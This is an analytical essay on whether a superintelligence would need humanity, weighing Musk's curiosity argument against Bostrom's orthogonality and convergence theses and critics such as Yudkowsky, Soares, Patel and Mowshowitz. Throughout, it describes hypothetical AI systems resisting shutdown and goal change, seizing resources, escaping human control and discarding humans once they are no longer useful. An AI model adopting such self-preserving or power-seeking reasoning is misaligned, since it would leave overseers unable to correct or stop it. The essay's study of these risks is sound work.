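# Would a superintelligence need humanity? Arguments from curiosity, knowledge and values, and the objections to them

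## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence would need humanity?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence fear that such a mind would push humanity aside or destroy it. Some reply that it would keep humanity because it would need people as subjects of study, sources of knowledge, collaborators, or guides to what matters. The best-known version of this reply comes from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who argues that an AI that wants to understand the universe would preserve humans because they are interesting.

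These replies are appealing because if a machine needs people for its own purposes, nobody has to solve the problem of making it care about them. But "need" can mean that something would help, as when a cook needs a sharper knife, or that it is indispensable, as when he needs oxygen. "Humanity" can mean a species, a civilisation or the particular people now alive. To judge whether a superintelligence would need humanity, we first have to define both words, along with a few terms from the theory of artificial minds.

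### Superintelligence and its goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, science and general wisdom. He left open what it would consist of (a computer, a network of computers, even cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

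Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, slightly changes this kind of definition to allow for tasks that people can already do perfectly. A superintelligence could not beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, for example, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a wide margin or as good as anything could be.

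Both definitions concern ability rather than information. A mind could reason better than everyone alive and still not know what a particular farmer has learned about her soil. The definitions therefore leave open whether humans would have anything to offer a superintelligence.

What a superintelligence would want is a separate question. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. A machine whose final goal is to play good chess will also seek electricity, but only because it can't play without power. "Want" does not have to imply feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro counts as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

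In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. In Bostrom's examples, an intelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or of calculating decimal places of pi indefinitely.

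The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and his argument requires only that such a man could be a superb planner.

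He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a brilliant mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay brilliant for long. His thesis is also only about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Critics' objections to the thesis matter most to the claim that an AI would need human values.

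If the thesis is right, nobody can work out what a mind would need just from knowing that it is superintelligent. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity, benevolence and humility among the traits that people associate with wisdom but should not assume a machine will have. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence that is curious, or one that values human welfare for its own sake. An AI that valued human welfare in this way would keep people because it cared about them, which is different from needing them.

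Final goals may vary almost without limit, but the means to them may be similar. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless machine, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He later summarized each drive in a sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), using the chess machine as his example. The machine can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. If more resources would help it play better chess, it should try to get them. By the same reasoning, it should try to improve its algorithms, copy itself, and resist any change to its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the machine would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

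Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. Certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, whatever else they want. He discusses five:

- survival
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- better reasoning
- better technology
- resources

He thinks "drive" is a misleading word for these, since it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. His counterexample is the tax return. Most people have no drive to fill one out, but they do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of many other things they want. As a result, people whose lives have little else in common send in the same form every year.

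The convergence has exceptions. Omohundro mentions a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which has no reason to survive. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little reason to become more intelligent itself. People disagree about how far the convergence extends and whether it would bring an AI that wants to understand the universe into conflict with humans.

Keeping humans alive is on neither man's list. Those who think a superintelligence would need humanity propose adding it, at least for some final goals. For example, they think an agent that wanted to understand the universe would want humans around for the same sort of reason that the chess machine wants electricity.

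### What humans might supply

People who think a superintelligence would need humanity disagree about what humans would provide. In Musk's argument, humans are an object of study, so they only have to exist and keep behaving like humans. They do not have to help with anything, or even know that the AI is watching them.

According to a second group of arguments, humans know things that a superintelligence would not, perhaps because the knowledge lies in practical skills and memories that nobody has written down. Here people are informants rather than specimens, so they have to be able to answer questions.

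A superintelligence might also need human labour. For now, it takes people to mine the ore, run the power stations and repair the machines. Humans might stay valuable to superintelligent AIs as trading partners, an idea Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention in their online *Resources for Chapter 5*. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against nearly all such hopes. In a broader version of the claim that AI would need us, it depends on a living planet that includes people.

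Finally, humans might supply values. An AI could be very good at finding out how to do things without knowing which of them are worth doing, or which truths are worth knowing. People would then be the ones to tell it.

### How strong a need

Philosophers have studied the word "need" carefully, mostly as it applies to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* starts from the sentence "Mary needs a hat". We can ask what she needs it for, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn, so the full sentence has the form "A needs X in order to Y". The political theorist Brian Barry held that every claim of need is short for a sentence of this form, so the only interesting questions are about Y, the end. David Wiggins disagreed. He thought that some needs are categorical, meaning that the word "need" already includes the purpose, which is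 to keep human beings from harm. When someone says that a baby needs a clean diaper, for example, nobody asks what for.

Claims about superintelligence belong with Mary's hat. "It will need us" is an unfinished sentence until someone names the goal.

Once the goal is specified, whether something is needed for it depends on a comparison between having that thing and not having it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, analyses a person's need for something in terms of how the expected quality of their life would differ with and without it. For an AI, the equivalent measure is progress towards its final goal. The comparison can then come out in at least four ways, which can be illustrated with a traveller who wants to cross a mountain range and could hire a guide.

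The guide is useful if the traveller gets across sooner with him than alone. He is the best available means if nothing else she could buy for the same money, such as a good map or a satellite receiver, would help her more. He is indispensable if she cannot cross without him. He is permanently indispensable if that remains true however often she crosses and however good the maps become.

If humans are the guide and a superintelligence is the traveller, these are the four strengths of need. Each implies the weaker ones, but none implies the next stronger one. It is easy to confuse them without noticing, for instance by concluding from the fact that AI companies cannot do without human workers today that no AI ever could.

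In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another online page for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that humans are useful for many things but say they aren't the best solution to most of them. They argue that an AI would bother keeping humanity only if humans were the best way to achieve one of its preferences. They believe humans fail this condition for almost any preference one can imagine, which their opponents deny.

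### What would survive

Suppose an argument of this kind succeeds, and the AI does keep what it needs. What is then left of humanity?

The "humanity" that a superintelligence needed might be only a record, such as genomes, libraries, films and perhaps scans of brains. It might also mean living humans, whether a few hundred in an enclosure or billions under guard. Or it might mean people who live well and are free to decide how to spend their lives. Most of those who hope that an AI would need humanity have this last outcome in mind, which requires much more than survival. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of "happy, healthy, free people" and doubt that these are the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

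An argument that a superintelligence would need humanity can support a weaker outcome without supporting a stronger one. For example, curators at a natural history museum might sincerely say that they need a rare frog species because they want to learn all they can about its genes. If they freeze tissue from several dozen animals, they will still have everything they need after the marsh dries out and the last frogs die. Their need is real, and it is strong because nobody can make the tissue afresh, but meeting it does not require keeping any frogs alive.

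The museum's curiosity would keep frogs alive only if the curators wanted to study something a freezer can't preserve, such as how frogs call and mate. A few tanks in the basement would be enough for that. The curators would keep frogs in a healthy marsh only if they had a question that required studying wild frogs, or if they were simply fond of frogs. So a strong need for something does not guarantee a good outcome for it. A superintelligence might always need a record of humanity but have no use for living people.

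### Four questions for any claim of need

These distinctions boil down to a test with four parts:

1. Which goal does the claim assume?
2. What do humans add to that goal?
3. Does a substitute exist?
4. How long does the need last?

The first three resemble an idea from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) proposed that one party depends on another more when it cares more about the goals the other helps it reach, and less when it can more easily reach those goals elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. A home builder depends on a lender more if he wants the house more, and less if there are more lenders. Emerson then equated the power of A over B with the dependence of B on A, which he wrote as Pab = Dba. He was writing about people and groups, but if the equation also applies to machines, humans' power over a superintelligence would equal its need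 for them.

Emerson also described two ways a dependent party can reduce its own dependence. It can come to care less about the goal, or it can cultivate other sources. A superintelligence with a reason to keep its final goals fixed would be unlikely to do the first. The second seems much more feasible, because it might be able to build the other source itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, for example, that even if a superintelligence benefited from diverse perspectives, it could design AI minds that were more diverse than humans and used less energy, and take advice from them instead.

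The question about time arises because instrumental goals can change. Bostrom points out that an agent has reason to keep its final goals but will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, and a need for humans is a subgoal. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only decimals of pi, in a situation where the best way to get them happens to be promoting human welfare. It would behave well in that situation, but if it later expected to get more decimals by destroying the human species than by cooperating, its conduct would change at once, even though its final goal had stayed the same.

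The museum example shows how the test works. The goal is to learn about the frog's genes, and the frogs provide tissue. A complete genome sequence on a disk could replace the tissue for only some purposes, because a sequence cannot show which genes were active in which organ. The need lasts until the curators have asked the last question the tissue could help them answer, after which they can stop keeping the tissue frozen.

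## How does Elon Musk argue from understanding the universe to preserving humanity?

Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Its aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (Pastis, 2023). Two days later, in a live audio talk on Twitter, Musk suggested a shorter version of the mission: "What the hell is really going on?" (Fortune, 2023).

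He thought this aim would also make the AI safe. In the same talk, as reported in Shin (2023), *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

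In 2023, Musk's curiosity argument was little more than a comparison between people and rocks, and people are clearly more interesting. He didn't compare people with anything an AI might build, or say how long an AI would stay interested in them.

He also took for granted that an interested AI would treat people well. Shin brought up the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

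### The older idea about consciousness

Musk gave curiosity as a reason to want more humans before he applied the idea to AI. He is fond of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel, in which a giant computer spends millions of years calculating the answer to life, the universe and everything. The answer, 42, is useless because nobody knows exactly what the question was. Musk concludes that finding the right questions is the hard part, and that we should expand consciousness to get better at it.

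This argument has some merit. An astronomer in ancient Alexandria who wondered why the planets wander across the sky couldn't have asked why distant galaxies are moving away from us, because nobody knew galaxies existed. It took many more people and many centuries before anyone could ask that question.

In an interview with the commentator Ben Shapiro, covered in *Elon Musk says his religion is ‘one of curiosity’* (Mollman, 2024), Musk said he wanted to expand "the scope and scale of consciousness", on Earth and beyond it, because this would help us understand the universe. It would take more conscious beings and better technology, enough to build a city on Mars and eventually to reach other stars. He concluded, "And therefore, we need more humans." He also thought we should assume that humanity is the only consciousness there is until we have firm evidence of aliens.

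In this version, humans do the understanding. If nothing else could be conscious, nobody would be left to understand the universe without them, and the case for keeping them would be very strong. But Musk didn't think consciousness had to be human. Mollman also quotes him from a 2022 podcast, on which he said he wanted people to have more children and "probably have digital consciousness, too". If machines can be conscious, they can expand consciousness without humans.

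In July 2026, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness and spread it into the far future, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). He said Mars was just a vehicle for that, and AI was now a very important part of it. In a transcript from the same interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. After that, he says, there would be nothing AI couldn't do better than people, "apart from being human perhaps".

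That doesn't leave humans much to offer as thinkers, but a superintelligence could still study them, and the curiosity argument relies on this.

Musk has not always sounded as if he relied on the argument. At the launch of Grok 4, a version of xAI's chatbot, in July 2025, he asked aloud whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and guessed that it would most likely be good (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). If it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". In the remarks Hetzner reported, Musk sounds hopeful and curious, but he doesn't mention the AI's curiosity.

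### The argument in 2026

Musk gave a much fuller version on 5 February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, for Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. Patel asked why a Grok that had "gone Terminator" wouldn't follow people to Mars. Musk answered that AI would eventually make up more than 99% of all intelligence, and that humans could hardly stay in charge of it. He said the best they could do was give it values that would lead it to spread intelligence through the universe. He thought xAI's mission would do this and also protect humanity.

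He made the case in pieces over several minutes. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. *To understand the universe, a mind has to exist and be curious.* Musk argues for existence, since "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist." He asserts that curiosity is necessary.
2. *Understanding requires intelligence and probably consciousness.* He asserts both, with an "I think" before consciousness.
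3. *So intelligence must grow in scale and scope.* He gives a reason for scope, which is that there are different types of intelligence. He asserts that scale must grow.
4. *A curious mind would want to see where humanity goes.* He argues for this by comparing Earth with Mars, which he loves but finds "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks.
5. *Removing humans would gain few resources and lose information.* He argues for both halves.
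6. *So the AI would preserve humanity and help it expand.* He argues for preservation. He mostly asserts expansion, on the grounds that a growing humanity is more interesting than none.

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like "distinct vectors". He had a point, because the first three steps don't mention humans. They require intelligence enhancement, meaning any increase in a mind's reasoning power or in the number or variety of minds at work, and an AI could achieve that by building more computers. Needing some intelligence also doesn't imply needing ever more of it.

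The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out the same gap in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. The goal of understanding the universe could mean that humans understand it, or only that some mind does. On the first reading, the AI needs humans, but only because its makers included them in the goal. On the second, any capable mind could meet the goal, and Musk expects AIs to be conscious and more intelligent than people.

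The word "scope" might provide another argument for preserving humans. Musk told Patel that "types of consciousness" matter as well as the amount, and that a slightly larger number of identical robots would be a poor exchange for humanity. If the human mind is a distinct type, destroying it would leave the universe with less variety. But this argument is weaker if the robots vary. Patel imagined an AI that made a million different varieties of robot and gave them their own star systems while people stayed on Earth. Humans would still add to that variety, though perhaps not much.

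The step about where humanity goes makes people a subject of study. Mowshowitz replies that if all the AI wants is an answer, the easiest one to find is "nowhere". The problem is real, because some ways of making a thing easier to understand are very bad for it. For example, an entomologist who only wanted to know where every ant in a colony was could kill them all and count the bodies.

Musk could answer that such an entomologist has learned almost nothing about ants. A mind that wanted to understand how complicated things develop would get more from a living civilisation than from a dead one. That seems right, but Mowshowitz notices that Musk's goal has changed from understanding the universe to having something interesting to watch. An AI looking for interesting things would also have to consider more than people and rocks. When Patel asked about "the thing it could turn us into", Musk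 went back to comparing humans with robots.

### What it would cost to leave humans alone

Musk's best-supported point is that an AI that killed everyone would lose more than it gained. He said eliminating humanity would get it only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, while it would lose "the information associated with humanity" and the chance to see how people might evolve.

Musk could have strengthened this point with a figure from earlier in the interview. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave humanity all the sunlight that falls on Earth and give up only about one part in two billion of its supply. Humans wouldn't have to be very interesting for the AI to do this, because they would only have to be worth slightly more to it than whatever else it could do with that energy.

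But preserving humanity would take up such a small share of an AI's resources only if the AI could already use the whole solar system. An AI that still depended on power stations and factories on Earth would be competing with people for land and electricity. Musk complained about such constraints in the same interview, citing permits, tariffs and slow utilities, and described how xAI had to cross from Tennessee into Mississippi to build a power plant because of permit trouble. He proposed putting the data centres in space. An AI might choose that solution too, but until space was available, removing humans would free up much more than a two-billionth of its resources.

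An AI that eliminated humanity would lose two kinds of information. The first already exists in books, genomes and recordings, and the AI could copy it beforehand. It would then have the information without the people, much as the museum has frozen tissue without the living frogs. The second is how humanity would develop over the next thousand years, which nobody can copy today. Only the second kind gives a curious AI a reason to keep people alive, unless it could learn the same thing from a simulation.

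Even an AI that kept humans because they were interesting would not need many of them. Musk said that wiping humanity out would be far less interesting than watching it "grow and prosper", but he skipped the outcomes in between, such as a few thousand people living on a reserve where the AI studies them. A curious AI might have no wish to see eight billion people become eighty billion, even if it could spare the sunlight to support them.

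### The chimpanzees

Patel had already raised this problem by pointing out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't "expanding chimpanzee footprint". This is a good test of the argument because it is a real case. Humans are curious and became much more intelligent than chimpanzees, one of their closest relatives, but learning about the universe did not give them any general wish to see chimpanzees spread.

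Musk replied that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees. We could exterminate them all, he said, and we've chosen not to.

That is true and somewhat reassuring, but Patel had asked about expansion, and Musk's answer was about survival. Chimpanzees did not choose the boundaries of their protected zones and cannot change them. Outside those zones, people have cut down much of the forest that chimpanzees live in, usually for timber or farmland rather than out of hostility to chimpanzees. The species is now endangered. If humanity were treated the same way, we would avoid extinction but lose most of what we care about.

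Curiosity is one reason people protect chimpanzees, but many people who have never studied one think it would be wrong to let them die out. Some of the people who were most curious about chimpanzees kept them in laboratory cages. The chimpanzee example therefore shows that a more powerful species can spare a weaker one, but not that it does so out of curiosity.

Patel then asked whether a protected zone was the best case for humans. Musk said that an AI "with the right values" would do better, and that he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation. He planned to stress this to Grok: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy." He pointed to Iain Banks's Culture novels as a picture of a good future. In them, vastly intelligent machines look after people, who can do more or less as they please.

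At this point the argument no longer relies on curiosity. An AI that looked after humans because they were its parents would value them for their own sake, without needing them for anything. Such an AI would be welcome, but somebody would have to work out how to give it those values. The curiosity argument was attractive because a wish to understand the universe was supposed to be enough.

Musk later adopted the comparison. He told Minton Beddoes that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of humans, and that the gap between AI and us would be much wider. He returned to it in a podcast with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and released on 20 October. According to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, he said that people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, so a superintelligence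 might not want to rule people. He also repeated that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and settle other planets.

These two reassurances don't fit together well. People mostly leave wild chimpanzees alone because they aren't particularly interested in them. An AI that found humans fascinating might not leave us alone, and one with no interest in us would have no reason to stop clearing land when it reached the land where we live.

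### Probabilities and control

Patel pointed out that Nazi and Soviet physicists had been good at finding the truth about physics, and asked why a truth-seeking Grok would care about human consciousness. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," Musk said, and he thought trying was better than not trying. He claimed that the future would be good to the degree that Grok kept to its mission, but he didn't promise that Grok would do so.

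Musk was just as cautious in a video clip quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*. He said his "intuition" was that a maximally curious AI is the safest kind, and that it would "probably foster humanity".

Even if each step in Musk's argument is likely, the conclusion can be more likely false than true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI adopts the goal of understanding the universe, an 80% chance that it then finds living humans worth studying, an 80% chance that it treats them well if so, and an 80% chance that it never loses interest. The chance that all four happen is about 41%. These figures are only an illustration, not Musk's, and an AI that failed one of the steps might still spare humanity for some other reason.

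Musk also conceded to Patel that he didn't expect people to control anything "vastly more intelligent" than they are. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he thought it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control. Patel suggested that this made him a sort of doomer who hoped the AI would keep us around because we're interesting. Musk said he was just trying to be realistic. In July he told Minton Beddoes that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He joked to Isaacson, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

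The concession means that much more depends on the curiosity argument. If people could still switch the AI off, they could treat its curiosity as an extra safeguard and step in if it led the AI to treat them badly. Without control, they would depend on the AI finding them interesting for as long as it was in charge. They couldn't correct it if it decided that it understood them well enough. They might live comfortably, but the AI would make the major decisions about their future.

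Mowshowitz gives Musk credit for admitting this, but wonders why Musk still plans to build such a machine. He quotes Rob Bensinger, who denies that our only chance is for an AI to find us worth keeping, since governments could agree to ban the development of superintelligence. Musk doesn't believe anyone can stop that development. He told Minton Beddoes that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". She reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He said the risk was still "not zero", but he had decided to look on the bright side.

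He may find that easier because his idea of a good future does not strictly require people. He told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to continue, "ideally" with human intelligence and consciousness included. He then called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted to make sure humans were at least "along for the ride". Mowshowitz concludes that Musk is pro-human in theory and pro-AI in practice. That may be too harsh, but if Grok learned its priorities from those remarks, it would put the survival of intelligence first and treat humanity's survival as desirable but secondary.

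## Is greater intelligence necessary for understanding the universe?

Musk gives the growth of intelligence a high priority because he thinks nobody can understand the universe without it. If he is wrong, an AI could pursue xAI's mission without expanding anything, and it would not need humanity to expand either.

Greater intelligence could be necessary for understanding something, or merely helpful, or helpful enough to be worth its cost. Johannes Kepler spent years calculating the orbit of Mars by hand and made several mistakes. More intelligence would have helped him, but it wasn't necessary, because he found the answer without it. It might not have been the best thing to spend money on either, since an assistant who was good at arithmetic could have saved him more time.

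### The case for becoming more intelligent

Bostrom thinks very different agents are likely to seek better reasoning, because it tends to lead to better decisions. He expects many of them to want information for the same reason.

Bostrom allows many exceptions. Thinking takes time, effort and storage, and an agent may have better uses for them. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less need for it. An agent may also want to stay ignorant of certain facts, or may gain from showing others that it doesn't know them.

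Irrational beliefs can be harmless. If someone's beliefs break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer him a set of bets that each look good to him but together guarantee a loss. But if he never bets, he may have little reason to fix those beliefs.

Bostrom thinks an agent has the strongest reason to increase its intelligence when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. It might then be able to shape the whole future to its liking, so extra intelligence would be very valuable to it.

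An AI that wanted to understand the universe would have a stronger reason than most agents to learn things. In standard models, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses, so a fact that will never affect its decisions is worth nothing. But Bostrom points out that these models assume nobody values knowledge for its own sake. An AI with understanding as its final goal would, and it might want to know the mass of a moon it will never visit.

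That still doesn't make more intelligence necessary, or always worth buying. Past a certain point, an AI would learn more by spending its next billion dollars on a telescope than on processors.

### Are some truths out of reach for humans?

Greater intelligence would be strictly necessary for understanding the universe if there were truths that a mind like ours could never grasp, however long it tried. The physicist David Deutsch denies that such truths exist. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that we can in principle understand anything that any other mind can.

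Deutsch draws on Alan Turing's discovery that one machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, if it has enough time and memory. An old laptop can run a supercomputer's program if its owner keeps adding storage and is prepared to wait. Deutsch thinks people have a similar universality in what they can explain, because we can invent and criticise theories without any fixed limit. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more than we do, but he thinks we could make up those differences with better tools.

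He also thinks it is a mistake to believe in a part of reality that we can't explain. Such a part could affect everything else, so we would have no reason to trust the explanations we do have. He considers this no better than believing in the supernatural.

Besides Turing's result, his view requires the assumption that being able to run any computation, together with human creativity, is enough to understand anything. Nobody has proved that. A patient clerk with a pencil could carry out every step of a chess program and beat a grandmaster without understanding why his moves were good.

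Speed and memory may also matter more than the word "only" suggests. If following an argument meant keeping ten thousand ideas in mind at once, or reading for a million years, no human would understand it. Deutsch could reply that people find ways to shorten long arguments. Long division was hard in Roman numerals, but ten-year-olds can do it in modern ones. This is a good reply, but some arguments may have no short version.

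In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn says that a kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to some things that humans understand, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be the first animals with no such limits.

His main example is consciousness. He thinks the brain produces it in some natural way, but that we can't form the concept that would explain how. We know our experiences only through introspection and neurons only by observing brains, and he doubts that either method will ever show us how the two are connected.

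McGinn has to assume that biology limits the concepts we can form, and that writing, mathematics and instruments don't extend those limits far enough. The evidence is his weakest point, because it is hard to tell whether an unsolved problem is beyond human ability. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three hundred years until Andrew Wiles succeeded. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with monkeys, because monkeys can't even ask questions about electrons, whereas people can easily ask how the brain produces consciousness.

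McGinn's general claim that human understanding has limits seems plausible to methodical sceptics and hard to refute, but he hasn't shown that consciousness lies beyond those limits.

Neither view gives Musk's argument much support. If Deutsch is right, a faster mind could reach an explanation sooner, but it could never reach one that we couldn't. There would then be no fundamentally different types of intelligence, so an AI couldn't value the human type for understanding what other types can't. If McGinn is right, it makes sense to want different types, but humans might not be able to understand what the others discover.

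### What intelligence can't supply

Some obstacles would remain for a mind of any intelligence, the most ordinary being a lack of observations. Kepler gave up a promising circular model because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's measurements by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Earlier measurements were too crude to reveal the error, so even a far better astronomer than Kepler would have had no grounds for rejecting the model if those were the only ones available.

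How much greater intelligence helps varies by subject. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics with medicine. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, so AI systems have made progress on old problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. A superintelligence would design better experiments and might need fewer of them. But to learn what a drug does to people over twenty years, it would have to wait, unless it already knew enough biology to simulate the effects accurately.

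Other observations will never be available. Nobody recorded what the first people to reach Australia said when they landed, and the sound waves are long gone. The expansion of the universe also puts most of space out of reach. Bostrom notes that remote regions are receding so fast that even a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light could never reach them. If a galaxy is more than roughly 16 billion light-years away, the light leaving it today will never arrive here. We can still see many such galaxies as they were long ago, but no amount of thinking will reveal what is happening in them now.

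A mind could also know all the rules and still be unable to work out their consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, but nobody can compute perfect play. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Intelligence helps with Go because a good player can ignore most moves. Some processes may have no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Turing proved a related result in 1936, showing that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A more intelligent mind might run an irreducible process faster, but it would still have to run every step.

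No part of the universe can hold a complete record of the whole. Suppose it takes N bits to specify the exact state of the universe, and a mind inside it can store n bits, where n is smaller than N. The universe can be in 2^N states and the mind's memory in only 2^n, so many different states of the universe would leave the mind with the same record, and it couldn't tell them apart. A complete record would also have to include the mind itself, with the record in it. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England laid out on English soil, which would have to include a smaller map of itself, which would include a still smaller one, and so on forever.

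If the universe has simple laws and had a simple beginning, a short description could cover everything in it. But a mind would still have to calculate the present from that description, with far fewer parts than the universe has.

"Understanding the universe" must therefore mean something more modest than knowing everything about it, such as knowing the basic laws and being able to explain many of the things that happen. No one knows how much intelligence that takes, though humans have already achieved some of this understanding.

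### Does understanding need different kinds of mind?

Musk's remark about different types of intelligence has some support from everyday experience. A committee whose members all trained under the same professor will tend to miss the same things. The best-known attempt to express this mathematically comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

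In one model of group problem-solving, a problem has a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A problem-solver starts at one solution and searches for better ones until it gets stuck. In a group, the solvers take turns. When one gets stuck, another tries to improve on the result, and the group stops when nobody can. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* compares this to exploring a rugged landscape in search of the highest peak, where each explorer can get stranded on a lower one.

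The theorem needs several assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that gets stuck gains nothing by trying again.
- Each solver, working alone, fails to find the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At any solution except the best one, at least one solver can find something better.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from a pool that can contain any number of copies of each, giving every solver some chance of selection. They conclude that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group beats a group of the best individual solvers from a larger draw. Page later summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

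In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is wrong as stated because it needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value. She also argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, and used a die to show how little it proves.

Suppose each face of a die represents a different problem solver, number one is the best, and all six together always find the best solution. Fifty throws pick a random group of fifty, which will almost certainly include all six solvers (the chance of missing one is less than one in a thousand) and so find the best solution. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best solvers will almost certainly give fifty copies of number one, which get stuck exactly where a single copy would. The random group does better because it contains all six solvers, including number one.

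Thompson also reran Hong and Page's computer simulation, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840, and got the same result. But when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

Later work has weakened the claim further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer. A replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* supports a milder conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but we can't reliably tell when from these models. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice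 Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when a group has to estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. Much of physics involves problems of the second kind.

The theorem applies better to AIs than to people. Thompson complained that an employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, but anyone with enough computers can run fifty copies of a program. If they all get stuck in the same places, the other forty-nine add only speed. So Musk is right that a universe full of identical robots would be bad at research, and a superintelligence would have a reason not to rely entirely on copies of itself.

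The theorem assumes that somebody can make progress wherever the others are stuck, so it doesn't follow that the team needs humans. The dispute is over whether a human could ever make progress where a superintelligence is stuck, and the mathematics can't settle that.

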